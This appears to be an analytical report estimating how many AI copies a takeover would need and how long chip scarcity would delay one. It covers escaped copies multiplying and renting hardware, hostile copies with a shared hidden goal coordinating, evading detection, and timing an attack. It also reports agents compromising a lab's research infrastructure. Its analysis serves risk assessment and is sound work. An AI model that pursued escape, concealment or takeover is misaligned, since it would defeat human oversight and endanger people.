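Compute, labour and the pace of progress all start at 1, and ρ (rho) measures how well one input can substitute for the other. If ρ is negative, the pace of progress has a ceiling, because with unlimited labour the labour term shrinks to zero and only the compute term remains. With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is ½ to the power of −5, or 32 times today's pace. Epoch AI has pointed to an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to −0.4, which gives a ceiling of less than 6 times today's pace. As ρ approaches zero, the ceiling disappears and the pace rises with the square root of labour.

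The formula gives these results when a company adds AI labour without adding chips for experiments:

| Value of ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 times the pace | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

The three rows hardly differ when labour grows tenfold, but they differ widely when it grows 100,000-fold. The dispute over experiments is therefore much more about how far a speed-up could go than about whether one would begin.

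Davidson thinks estimates from factories are a poor guide to AI research. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changed by about a factor of two, but the argument relies on applying them to changes by factors of thousands. They also measure only the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become cleverer and faster too. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers were asked how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times.

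Davidson also doubts the ceilings. With ρ at −0.4, even trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make progress six times as fast. He finds any ceiling below tenfold implausible, because such researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop the unpromising ones early and remove waste from every part of the software. They might also improve AI in ways that need few experiments, such as building better tools around existing models. The formula assumes that progress stalls if any essential input stalls, but only one of these routes would have to work.

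This is partly a matter of intuition, and Davidson grants that a sceptic could simply accept a low ceiling. His argument about the number of experiments is easier to check. He points out that researchers need experiments, and that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many at a given level of ability. Sceptics can answer that only experiments nearly as large as the largest models count, and that their number stays fixed because the largest models grow too. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithms have kept improving.

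That history is evidence against the sceptics, but it isn't conclusive, because the total computing power available for research also grew enormously over the same ten years. Nobody has seen what happens when labour multiplies while the supply of chips stays the same.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure directly how easily computing power and labour can replace each other in AI research. They collected figures on staff, wages, chip prices and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, to see whether the companies used more computing power per employee as it became cheaper relative to wages. The companies used much more, which suggests that computing power and labour can easily replace each other. They then repeated the analysis with near-frontier experiments in place of raw computing power, and the result reversed. Each experiment had become more expensive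 relative to wages because models had grown so much. Labour and experiments now looked like near-perfect complements, meaning that extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

The data aren't enough to choose between the two versions. There are only 27 observations, and the authors had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of what each company used for training. That assumption matters most for the version with experiments, because it effectively holds the number of experiments constant.

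Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion" at 10% to 40%. He means that within a year, better algorithms alone, on existing hardware, have the same effect as using 100,000 times more computing power for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the chips for training could run short as well. A better algorithm is of limited use to a company until the company has trained a better model with it.

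### The speed-up so far

In November 2026, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's researchers think Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though they would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They also guess that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts the company five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

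The factor of 1.7 applies to overall progress, so it can't be compared directly with the scenario's factors of 10 and 50, which apply to algorithms alone. If algorithms account for half of progress, they would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast to speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.7.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, uses this to estimate how much more work researchers are getting done. She assumes that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast, and that labour and experiments matter equally, so that progress rises with the square root of labour. On those assumptions, researchers would be getting four to nine times as much work done. She raises her estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easiest discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, estimated that they were getting about twelve times as much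 done.

These numbers fit the formula that includes experiments, but they fit every row of the table, because ten times the labour gives 2.4 to 3.2 times the pace whichever value of ρ is right. Anthropic's experience is good evidence that AI can speed up research with today's supply of chips, but it doesn't help predict where the speed-up would stop.

The evidence also comes from a single company, and outsiders can't check most of it. According to Cotra, the published report leaves out a majority of what the investigators found most informative, including their reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI.

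It still changed the forecasters' minds. Lifland and colleagues all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AIs. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AIs able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

### Between faster research and a takeover

The indirect threshold depends on the claim that better AI will supply whatever else a takeover requires. For that to happen, the gains from research must keep contributing to further research. In Whitfill and Wu's model, whether they do depends partly on λ and partly on φ (phi), which represents how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If labour can replace experiments, progress on a fixed stock of chips keeps accelerating only when φ and λ add up to more than 1.

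Suppose φ is 0.3. If λ is 0.8, φ + λ is 1.1, and by the time algorithms are a hundred times better, they are improving 1.6 times as fast as at the start. If λ is 0.5, the sum is 0.8, and they are improving only 0.4 times as fast. The same number of AI researchers could therefore set off either runaway progress or a burst that fades, depending on λ. If labour can't replace experiments, runaway progress is much harder to reach, because φ alone would have to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since human researchers could then have set off runaway progress without AI.

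Even very fast research would run into limits. *AI 2027* gives the example of AIs that make algorithmic progress a hundred times as fast as humans do. The cost of training a model like GPT-4 might then halve every few days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the improvements ran out. That would reduce the cost by a factor of 32 to about 1,000.

The research copies would also have to be hostile, or build something that was. Copies that escaped from their developer would have difficulty doing the research on their own. In the forecast for late 2027, OpenBrain uses almost six times as many chips for its AIs' experiments as for running the AIs themselves, and still more to train the next model. An escaped group with 1% of the world's chips could run more researchers than all the laboratories employ, but it would need most of those chips to test their ideas. It would also be competing with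 companies that had many times as many chips.

Hostile copies inside a company would not have this problem, because the company would pay for the experiments and the training. In the scenario, the danger comes from Agent-4, which has goals that conflict with OpenBrain's and does the company's research at a speed its human staff can barely follow. A few hundred thousand copies, running on 6% of the company's chips, are enough to do this.

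At that point people can still switch the copies off. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted its Astra models to more secure systems, and the computing power its researchers gave them fell by 59% in a week. The company had kept control of its AIs but had not slowed down much, since the researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models and the total in use hardly changed.

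## Arguments that far fewer copies would be enough

Comparing AI copies with workers, soldiers or researchers makes sense only if a copy is something like a person. In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that it is. They accept that humans would need a civilisation behind them to take over the world, but see little reason to expect the same of an AI, because it could be far more capable than any human.

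They also doubt that AIs would have to build their own mines and factories before taking over. An AI could use human computers, machines and laboratories until it had something better. A takeover could then come well before AIs were self-sufficient, which Cotra also thinks is possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a handful of humans started naked on the savannah, and their descendants built a technological civilisation. But that took many thousands of years, and there were billions of people by the end. The example suggests that a small group can grow into a powerful one, but not that it can take over while it is still small.

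### From ability to numbers

Yudkowsky and Soares also have an argument for readers who still think the number of copies matters. They estimate that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025, which they compare to a small nation. They expect that once AIs are capable enough for a million instances to take over, a million will be running soon after.

1. At some point a model becomes capable enough that a million copies of it could take over.
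2. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing and takes minutes.
3. By then its developer has enough chips for about a million copies, or soon will.
4. So a million copies will be running soon after the model becomes capable enough.

The compute-scarcity argument denies the third step. Software can spread in minutes, but the chips have to exist already.

For a model like GPT-5, the third step seems sound. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain their figure of 200,000, and it may be low. Epoch AI's figure of 19 trillion tokens a day is 220 million a second, enough for 2.2 million copies writing 100 tokens a second each. But the two figures may count different things. If 480,000 chips were running OpenAI's models, 200,000 instances would have had 2.4 chips each, which seems more like the number of times the model was loaded into memory, with many users sharing each one. Even so, 200,000 would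 become a million in 14 months if it grew as fast as OpenAI's computing power, which Epoch AI found was quadrupling every year.

Epoch AI's 7 million human-equivalents of GPT-5 could do only a narrow set of tasks, so GPT-5 clearly didn't lack numbers. A model that could take over might need far more computing power per copy. Suppose that OpenAI's fleet reaches 6.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, as Epoch AI's expected growth implies, and that every chip runs copies of such a model.

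| H100-equivalents per copy | Copies at the end of 2026 | Time to reach a million if the fleet quadruples every year | Time if it triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 million | none | none |
| 10 | 680,000 | 3 months | 4 months |
| 100 | 68,000 | 1.9 years | 2.4 years |
| 1,000 | 6,800 | 3.6 years | 4.5 years |

Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power corresponds to the first row. The delay is short unless a copy needs roughly a hundred times that much, and better software would shorten it further. Chip supply also appears to be still growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled from the previous quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

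But the argument depends on the threshold being a million copies. If a takeover needed a billion copies at one chip each, the wait would be the same as in the last row. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is good against a threshold in the millions, but weaker against one near the size of humanity. They put little weight on it themselves, because they don't expect an AI instance to be much like an individual human.

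The 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1* describes a route to superintelligence that would need hardly any copies. It predicts that a new kind of AI, different from language models, will go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent with 0 to 30 person-years of research. Ten copies working around the clock at human speed would do 30 person-years of work in a year. The essay acknowledges that this belief is unusual and contrasts it with *AI 2027*, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years.

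### Enough to start growing

Karnofsky's best-known scenario begins with 300 million copies, but in the appendix to his Cold Takes essay he considers what would happen if people deliberately limited human-level AI to a tiny part of the world's computing power. He describes this situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Anyone who can buy or rent a lot of computing power can run a lot of AIs, then use the money and research those AIs produce to run more. A single AI outside human control might therefore be enough to start this process.

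The threshold that matters for safety is then the number of copies needed for the population to start growing, though the population that eventually confronts humanity might still have to be enormous. Karnofsky even thinks a world with few AIs could be more dangerous in many ways, because an escaped AI would have little competition for server space.

Whether a small group grows depends on how many further copies each one produces, on average, before people shut it down. Call this number R, as epidemiologists do for infections. If R is below 1, the group eventually dies out. If R is above 1, and copies multiply and get shut down at random, independently of one another, then for a group of n copies:

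**chance that the group dies out = (1/R)^n**

When R is 2, a single copy has a 50% chance of dying out and a group of ten has a 0.1% chance. When R is 1.1, the chance of dying out is 91% for one copy, 39% for ten and less than 1% for fifty. So a few dozen copies are probably enough to begin with, provided that copies can multiply at all. Otherwise, even a thousand are too few. Under these assumptions, the threshold depends much more on security and monitoring than on the number of chips.

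The supply of chips still affects how fast and how far the group could grow. Going from one copy to a million takes 20 doublings. At one chip per copy, the early doublings need hardly any hardware, but growing from 10 million copies to 20 million would take half of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. A chip shortage would therefore slow growth most once the group was already large.

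It's debatable how easily AIs could get enough hardware in Karnofsky's scenario. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, even Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies, so a customer with enough money doesn't have to build a data centre. But the rental market was tight in 2026, and a handful of companies control much of it. People who had chosen to restrict human-level AI would also have a strong reason to check who was renting large numbers of chips and why. The scenario is most worrying if they restrict the AIs but don't monitor who uses the hardware.

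### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Some small groups in history have grown in this way. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three conquests of the early 1500s in which a few hundred or a thousand Europeans defeated far larger opponents.

| Commander | European force | Local support | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–1521 | About 500 men on landing, 1,000 at the final assault | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors at the final assault | 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors, from an empire of several million people |
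| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | Some of the Inca generals | The Inca empire, much bigger than the Aztec one |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 soldiers | Allies from local conflicts | Several wealthy states, some with more cannons than he had |

Kokotajlo wrote this to rebut what he calls the "China argument". China is far more capable than any single human and still can't take over the world, so an AI would supposedly need to be stronger than everyone else combined. He thinks the conquests disprove that argument. The Europeans had better weapons and more experience of dealing with strangers, but their advantages were modest, and they often fought among themselves. Cortés even had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him.

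The table can also be read less alarmingly, because Spaniards made up only about 1% of Cortés's army at the final assault. His 500 men were enough to begin the conquest but nowhere near enough to finish it. Kokotajlo accepts this, and in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as persuading people to obey you, with each victory bringing allies for the next battle. The analogy therefore supports the claim that a small number of copies would be enough to start growing, and it suggests that some of the growth could come from human supporters instead of extra copies.

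Those supporters had their own aims. In the discussion after the talk, one commenter pointed out that Mexico was home to many mutually hostile peoples, who looked for allies against each other and against the strongest local power. The Spanish mostly left local rulers and systems of tribute in place, and in many areas replaced the Aztecs at the top. If this explains the Spanish success, the number of copies needed for a takeover depends on how divided humans are. An AI that could offer one country or company an advantage over its rivals would need fewer copies than one that faced a united opposition.

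Disease is the most serious objection. In comments on the Alignment Forum version of the post, Matthew Barnett argued that smallpox and other Old World diseases were mostly responsible for the conquests in the Americas. He cited estimates that smallpox killed 60% to 90% of the Inca population within a few years, and noted that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity, until the late 19th century. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He also argued that even a 90% loss of strength would change the lesson only from "a small force can conquer a region 10,000 times its size" to "1,000 times".

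Barnett thought this missed the point, because a society that has lost 90% of its people may have no working chain of command and so may lose far more than 90% of its power. Kokotajlo answered that the death toll at the time of the conquests was closer to 50%, and that Cortés had captured the emperor and found powerful allies before smallpox reached the Aztecs. He added a caveat to his post that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three history books.

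The technology may also have mattered more than he allows. Another commenter quoted a military historian who says that Native American military technology was thousands of years behind the Old World's, and that Portuguese warships were practically unbeatable in the Indian Ocean. If that's right, these cases involved a large advantage in weapons, so they are weak evidence about what an AI that is only slightly ahead could do.

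Kokotajlo admits that he is not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI. The discussion also largely leaves out an important difference. Unlike the Spaniards who fought the Aztecs, AI copies could be switched off, because they run on hardware that belongs to the people they would be trying to defeat, at least until they have their own chips. Carlsmith gave AIs only a 40% chance of taking over even if they escaped, sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage. Kokotajlo thinks this estimate is too low, but it is reasonable to doubt that AIs that caused enormous harm would go on to win permanent control.

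### Does a fast takeover need a civilisation's worth of thought?

The engineer Jacob Cannell thinks AI is dangerous but doubts that one human-level system could overpower humanity within days. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) disputes a scenario known as "foom", in which an AI improves itself from the ability of one human to that of human civilisation in days or hours. Cannell took the ability of human civilisation to mean the equivalent of 10 billion human brains. If each brain needs 10 GPUs (the most common type of AI chip) and 10 kilowatts, the AI needs 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts. If each GPU is equivalent to one H100, the AI needs 5,000 times all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025.

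Critics thought the target was far too high. One argued that it was too high by a factor of at least 100,000, because humans waste so much effort coordinating with one another and most aren't working on anything relevant to a takeover. Dividing the target by 100,000 would leave 100,000 brains and a million GPUs, which is fewer GPUs than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Cannell replied that a takeover would probably need fewer than 10 billion brains. That figure was his estimate of what it would take to invent a much better kind of computer quickly, a task he compared with all the intellectual work behind today's chip factories. It is therefore a limit on how fast one AI could get far ahead of humanity, and keeping the number of copies below it would not guarantee safety.

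Cannell's argument about training is more useful for judging how fast a small group of AIs could improve. An AI that redesigns itself has to train the new version, and he supposes that each step up in ability needs ten times as much computation as the one before. He estimates that a human-level system takes 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP to train, and that the world's high-end GPUs in 2023, fewer than a million, could together do about 10^26 FLOP a day. At the upper estimate, an AI that controlled all of them would need about ten days to train the first version above human level.

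That limit has loosened. Twenty million H100-equivalents running at their rated speed can do 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP in a week, enough for two steps from 10^26 FLOP. But this assumes the AI controls all of them and can train efficiently across data centres worldwide. Cannell guessed that only about 10% of the GPUs were available to rent. With 10% of today's larger stock, the AI could take one step in a week, and the next would take about eight weeks.

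The earlier post *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that brains are already efficient, which leaves less room for machines to improve. One critic replied that an AI doesn't have to fit inside a skull, so a superintelligence could make a brain the size of a factory and run it on the output of a single power station. This is a good answer to the argument about efficiency, but a weaker answer to the argument about speed, since factories take time to build and someone has to supply them with chips.

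Cannell also thinks the threshold rises over time. Each year without a sudden explosion gives humanity more chips, better AI tools and more ability to resist, so an attacker has to be stronger than the year before. His threshold is therefore relative to humanity's strength, and its rise protects people only if the AIs they rely on stay on their side.

### Weak AIs and rival AIs

A computational physicist who writes as titotal makes a different case for a high threshold in *The bullseye framework*. He argues that most AIs that could count as generally intelligent would be unable to conquer the world, just as eight billion generally intelligent humans are unable to. All complex software has bugs, and developers fix the ones that affect an AI's normal work, not ones that would appear only in a takeover attempt. Parts of any takeover plan would also be impossible to calculate in advance, so the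 AI would have to experiment, which takes time and gives people a chance to notice.

A commenter objected that companies will train AIs in much of what a takeover requires, because strategic planning, cybersecurity and running large organisations are all valuable. This seems right, and titotal's expectation that specialised systems would beat general ones looks weaker now that the leading models are general. His point about flaws has held up better, since the models that failed Epoch AI's employee tests were excellent at some tasks but made serious errors of judgement in others.

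He also expects AIs with different goals to be one another's enemies. Each one has to decide whether to attack now or wait until it is stronger, while new and more capable rivals keep appearing. In a simple model, he divides the chance of defeating humanity by the number of AIs that would compete for control afterwards:

**chance of ending up in control = chance of defeating humanity ÷ number of competing AIs**

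Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of taking over if it attacks today, and that this chance doubles every year. If the number of competitors grows by half each year, its chance of ending up in control is 2.4% after three years, so it should wait. If the number triples each year, its chance falls to 0.3%, so it should attack at once, even though it will almost certainly fail. Humanity would then see many failed attempts before it faced a serious one, and each would lead to better defences.

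Another commenter replied that if one AI doesn't destroy the world, people will build a more capable one. According to titotal, this argument leaves out what people learn between attempts. If defences improve faster than AIs do, later attempts are even less likely to succeed, and each rogue AI might face a thousand equally powerful safe ones. OpenAI's response to the July 2026 compromise partly supports both views, since the company tightened its security but kept training new models.

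### Copies that act together

In Titotal's argument, rival AIs weaken each other, while Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate. He argues that if AIs are willing to cooperate against humans, their combined numbers and resources matter, which is his reply to people who hope for a balance of power between many AIs. A million copies could therefore be one force of a million or a thousand hostile groups of a thousand, depending on whether they cooperate.

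Copies of a single model are the most likely to act together. If training gave the model a goal, every copy probably has it, so the copies don't need pay or threats to cooperate. They may also be able to share what they learn. A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* points out that training AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, may have involved 512 or more separate instances whose improvements the developer kept combining. A human organisation of the same size would spend much of its time on meetings, training and internal disputes. A threshold based on the size of human organisations may therefore be too high for copies with a shared goal.

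Cooperation between different models is less certain. Even a new version of the same model could have slightly different goals, which would make it a competitor of the old one. Titotal gives an example with two AIs. If both wait and grow, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one attacks while the other waits, the attacker has a 51% chance and the other has 10%. If both attack, each has a 20% chance. Each AI therefore improves its own chances by attacking, whether or not the other attacks, even though both would have better chances if they both waited.

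The result depends on a difference of one percentage point, so if the attacker's advantage were slightly smaller, an AI would do better to wait as long as the other AI waited too. Other commenters suggested that AIs might agree on a compromise between their goals, though each would need a way to know that the other would keep its word. Partial cooperation may be enough, since Pizarro's conquistadors fought a civil war among themselves and still held Peru.

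Being identical also has a disadvantage, because identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a plan includes a problem that each copy has a 1% chance of solving. If their attempts are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 copies succeeds. If they all fail because of the same blind spot, 300 copies do no better than one, and adding more would not help. An estimate of the threshold will therefore be too low if it treats each copy as an independent attempt.

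Larger groups are also easier to catch. If each hostile copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of doing something that gives it away, people have a 26% chance of catching at least one out of 100 copies within 30 days, and a 95% chance with 1,000 copies. One discovery could expose all of them, since investigators who find a hidden goal in one copy have reason to suspect every other copy of the same model. The formula for a growing group assumes that copies are shut down independently, so if a single discovery can end the whole group, the formula greatly overstates the advantage of starting with fifty copies.

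A group of AIs that people are likely to discover early would have to be strong enough to win in the open. Karnofsky acknowledges that people could then attack or shut down the few sites that hold most of the servers, which would drastically reduce the number of AIs. He expects some warning signs but doesn't count on people acting in time, because civil wars and revolutions can break out very quickly once people see a chance to win together.

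## How many years of protection each threshold implies

If a takeover needs more copies than hostile AIs can run today, the scarcity of chips protects humanity until the supply catches up. How long that takes depends on how far the threshold exceeds the current number of copies and how fast that number grows. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many years the protection would last, but the calculation is short.

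A few writers have estimated similar periods. In a comment on *Counting AGIs*, Byrnes allows for a few months of containment before a human-level AI runs on most of the world's chips. But that delay comes from the time a model takes to spread, so it would occur even if chips were plentiful. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson asks how long it would take to go from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can do all of them. The number of copies matters to his answer, because developers must be able to run enough of them to do the work. But his end point is an automated economy, and a takeover could come sooner. A commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* agrees that running the whole economy on human-level AIs would take too much computing power for the next few years, but thinks AIs will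 improve their own algorithms and reach a point of no return before they have automated much of it.

### The formula

Suppose that the world's AI chips can run N human-equivalents today, that this number grows by a factor of g every year, and that hostile AIs control a share s of the chips. After t years, the hostile AIs have s × N × gᵗ human-equivalents. The protection ends when that product reaches the threshold. Solving for t gives:

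**years of protection = ln(threshold ÷ (hostile share × current human-equivalents)) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)**

The fraction inside the first logarithm is the factor by which the hostile population still has to grow. The second logarithm measures how much of that growth happens in a year. Logarithms to any other base would give the same answer as the natural logarithm, ln.

Epoch AI's middle estimate for Nvidia's newest chips in late 2025 is 6 billion tokens a second. At the cautious rate of 8 million tokens per working day, that equals 65 million human-equivalents. Hostile AIs with 1% of that capacity would have 650,000 human-equivalents, and a threshold of 100 million is 154 times as many. If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, 1% of it would reach the threshold in 4.1 years (ln 154 / ln 3.4).

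When the hostile AIs already have more copies than the threshold, the fraction is below 1 and the result is negative. With a threshold of 10,000, the same inputs give −3.4 years, which puts the crossing in mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT. No model at that time was capable of a takeover, so the date is meaningless. A negative result means only that the number of chips is no longer an obstacle, and the copies may still lack the ability to take over.

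### The tenfold rule

Raising the threshold tenfold adds ln(10) ÷ ln(g) years of protection, whatever the starting threshold. If g, the factor by which the supply grows each year, is 3.4, that is 1.9 years. It is 1.5 years if g is 4.6 and one year if g is 10.

The lowest of these growth rates is Epoch AI's estimate for a fixed model and a fixed length of request. The middle one is Li's measurement of growth in the capacity to run agents. Tenfold growth would require chip capacity to keep growing 3.4-fold a year while better software cut the computing power each copy needs by about two-thirds a year. Epoch AI found that actual use, measured in tokens processed, was also rising roughly tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers, though some of that growth may have come from small models.

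Under the rule, large disagreements about the threshold become much smaller disagreements about timing. Thresholds of 100 million and 1 billion human-equivalents would be reached less than two years apart. Thresholds of 1 million and 5 billion differ by a factor of 5,000, but would be reached only seven years apart at 3.4-fold annual growth, or 3.7 years apart at tenfold annual growth.

An error of a given factor in either the hostile share or the conversion rate moves the date by the same amount, because both are inside the same logarithm. If a human-equivalent needs ten times as many tokens as assumed, the wait is 1.9 years longer at 3.4-fold annual growth. A security measure that kept hostile AIs to 0.1% of the chips instead of 1% would also add 1.9 years, the same delay as if a takeover needed ten times as many copies.

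### The wait from December 2026

At 3.4-fold annual growth, the 65 million human-equivalents estimated for late 2025 have become about 220 million in the year or so since. The table applies the formula to four thresholds: 10,000 (about the staff of the frontier laboratories), 1 million (the number Yudkowsky and Soares use in their argument), 100 million (twice Amodei's country of geniuses), and 5 billion (the world's working-age population). The results are an illustration, not a published forecast.

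| Threshold (human-equivalents) | Years from late 2025: 1% share, growth of 3.4 | Years from December 2026: 1% share, growth of 3.4 | 1% share, growth of 10 | 100% share, growth of 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | passed | passed | passed | passed |
| 1 million | 0.4 | passed | passed | passed |
| 100 million | 4.1 | 3.1 | 1.7 | passed |
| 5 billion | 7.3 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

On these assumptions, 1% of the world's chips could do the work of a million people by the spring of 2026. If every copy of every capable model were hostile, they would have reached the threshold of 100 million at about the same time, and only the threshold of 5 billion would still give any protection.

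The column for tenfold growth applies that rate only from December 2026. If the supply had already grown tenfold during 2026, the waits in that column would be 1.2 and 2.9 years.

The starting figure of 220 million omits some factors that partly cancel out. It covers only the type of chip that made up 40% of the world's AI computing power, and including the rest would shorten each wait by up to nine months. But it also assumes that the chips run Kimi K2.6. A model like GPT-5.5 may cost nearly four times as much to run, which would lengthen each wait by about 13 months. If capacity grew 4.6-fold in 2026, as Li's measurement suggests, the waits would be three months shorter.

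If 65 million human-equivalents grew 3.4-fold each year, they would reach 750 million by the end of 2027. That is just above the range Li and Bye project from chip production, which is 140 million to 700 million full-time employees for today's best models. They warn that delays in building data centres could hold back some of those chips.

Their projection for a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, gives 8 billion employees. By that count, the world's chips would pass even the 5 billion threshold around the end of 2027, about a year and a half earlier than in the table. But that count treats an hour of a cheap model's time as equal to an hour of a person's, which is a much more generous conversion than 8 million tokens a day. An argument about takeover that uses the 8 billion figure would first need to explain why copies of a cheap model would be good enough.

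### Changing one input at a time

A 100 million threshold, a 1% hostile share and 3.4-fold growth give 3.1 years of protection from December 2026. The next table compares the inputs by changing one in each row and keeping the others the same.

| Input | Change that shortens the wait | Years | Change that lengthens it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 million | passed | 5 billion | 6.3 |
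| Hostile share | 100% | passed | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| Conversion rate | 240,000 tokens a day | 0.3 | the computing power of a brain | 4.7 |
| Length of requests | 8,000 tokens | 2.1 | 128,000 tokens | 5.1 |
| Yearly growth | 10 times | 1.7 | 2.5 times | 4.2 |

The threshold matters most because published values differ so much. A threshold of 5 billion copies would be reached seven years later than one of 1 million. The gap would be much wider with a threshold of one or a few copies, which Byrnes thinks might be enough to release a pandemic.

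The hostile share is nearly as important, and unlike the other inputs it could change in a day. If investigators learned that every copy of a widely used model had the same hidden goal, the share might turn out to be 30% instead of the 1% they had assumed, which would shorten the protection by 2.8 years. A calculation that uses 1% therefore assumes that people can keep most AIs on their side, which depends little on the supply of chips.

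A company's share of the world's computing power can also grow steadily. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, so its share rose by about a third. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Suppose all the AIs at one company turn hostile, and the company starts with 12% of the world's capacity. They would reach the threshold of 5 billion in 4.3 years if the company's share stayed the same, but in 3.5 years if it kept rising by a third each year.

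The dates in the table vary by more than four years depending on how computing power is converted into workers. If one worker equals 240,000 tokens a day, the speed of human thought, the threshold of 100 million is about three months away. The conversion based on Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power is at the other extreme. It gave OpenAI about a seventh as many workers as the rate of 8 million tokens a day did. The choice of conversion method affects the date more than any plausible error in the count of chips.

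Epoch AI estimated how many workers OpenAI's AI was worth in 2025, and the top of its interval was 750 times the bottom. At 3.4-fold growth a year, multiplying by 750 takes 5.4 years, so the uncertainty in that estimate equals more years of growth than the 3.1-year wait.

Growth has the smallest effect in the table, but unlike the effects of the other inputs, it increases with the threshold. A tenfold change in the share adds or removes 1.9 years at any threshold, while a change in growth lengthens or shortens the whole wait proportionally. Slowing growth from tenfold to 2.5-fold a year adds 2.5 years to the wait for 100 million copies and about five years to the wait for 5 billion. The growth rate therefore matters more to people who believe the threshold is high.

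Changing one input at a time can hide the combined effect of several errors. If the hostile share and the conversion rate are each off by a factor of ten, the date could move by 3.8 years if the errors reinforce each other, or not at all if they cancel. Scarce chips would give nearly 14 years of protection, but only if four assumptions all hold, namely a threshold of 5 billion, a hostile share of 0.1%, the longest requests and growth of 2.5 times a year.

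### When growth changes

The formula assumes that the supply grows by the same factor every year. That factor combines growth in chip capacity, gains in efficiency, and changes in how much work each copy does to finish a task.

**yearly growth factor = growth in chip capacity × gain in efficiency ÷ growth in computation per task**

If chip capacity grows 3.4-fold and efficiency gains only offset the extra computation each task takes, the factor is 3.4. With the same chip growth, if efficiency triples and tasks take no more computation than before, the factor is about 10. The next table shows how changing the factor after December 2026 affects the two higher thresholds, with a hostile share of 1%.

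| After December 2026 | Years to 100 million | Years to 5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stays at 3.4 times a year | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Growth drops at once to 2.5 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Chip production slows sharply after 2027 | 5.0 | 12 |
| The price of a completed task stops falling | 6.5 | 13 |
| The price of a given performance falls ninefold a year | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Running costs fall tenfold overnight, then growth returns to 3.4 | 1.2 | 4.4 |

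**Slower growth in chip production.** Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. By July, Nvidia had started shipping its new Rubin chips but had not booked any sales of them.

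AI 2027's compute forecast expects a sharper slowdown after 2027. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the silicon wafers for nearly all advanced AI chips. In 2023 AI chips took up at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines, so AI chip production could grow by using more of the existing lines. The forecast puts that share at up to about 40% by 2027, which leaves much less room to grow this way, and TSMC adds only about 15% to its capacity each year. The number of AI chips made would then grow about 1.25-fold a year instead of 1.65-fold. Each new chip would still be about 1.35 times as powerful as one made the year before, so the total computing power of the chips made each year would grow about 1.7-fold annually.

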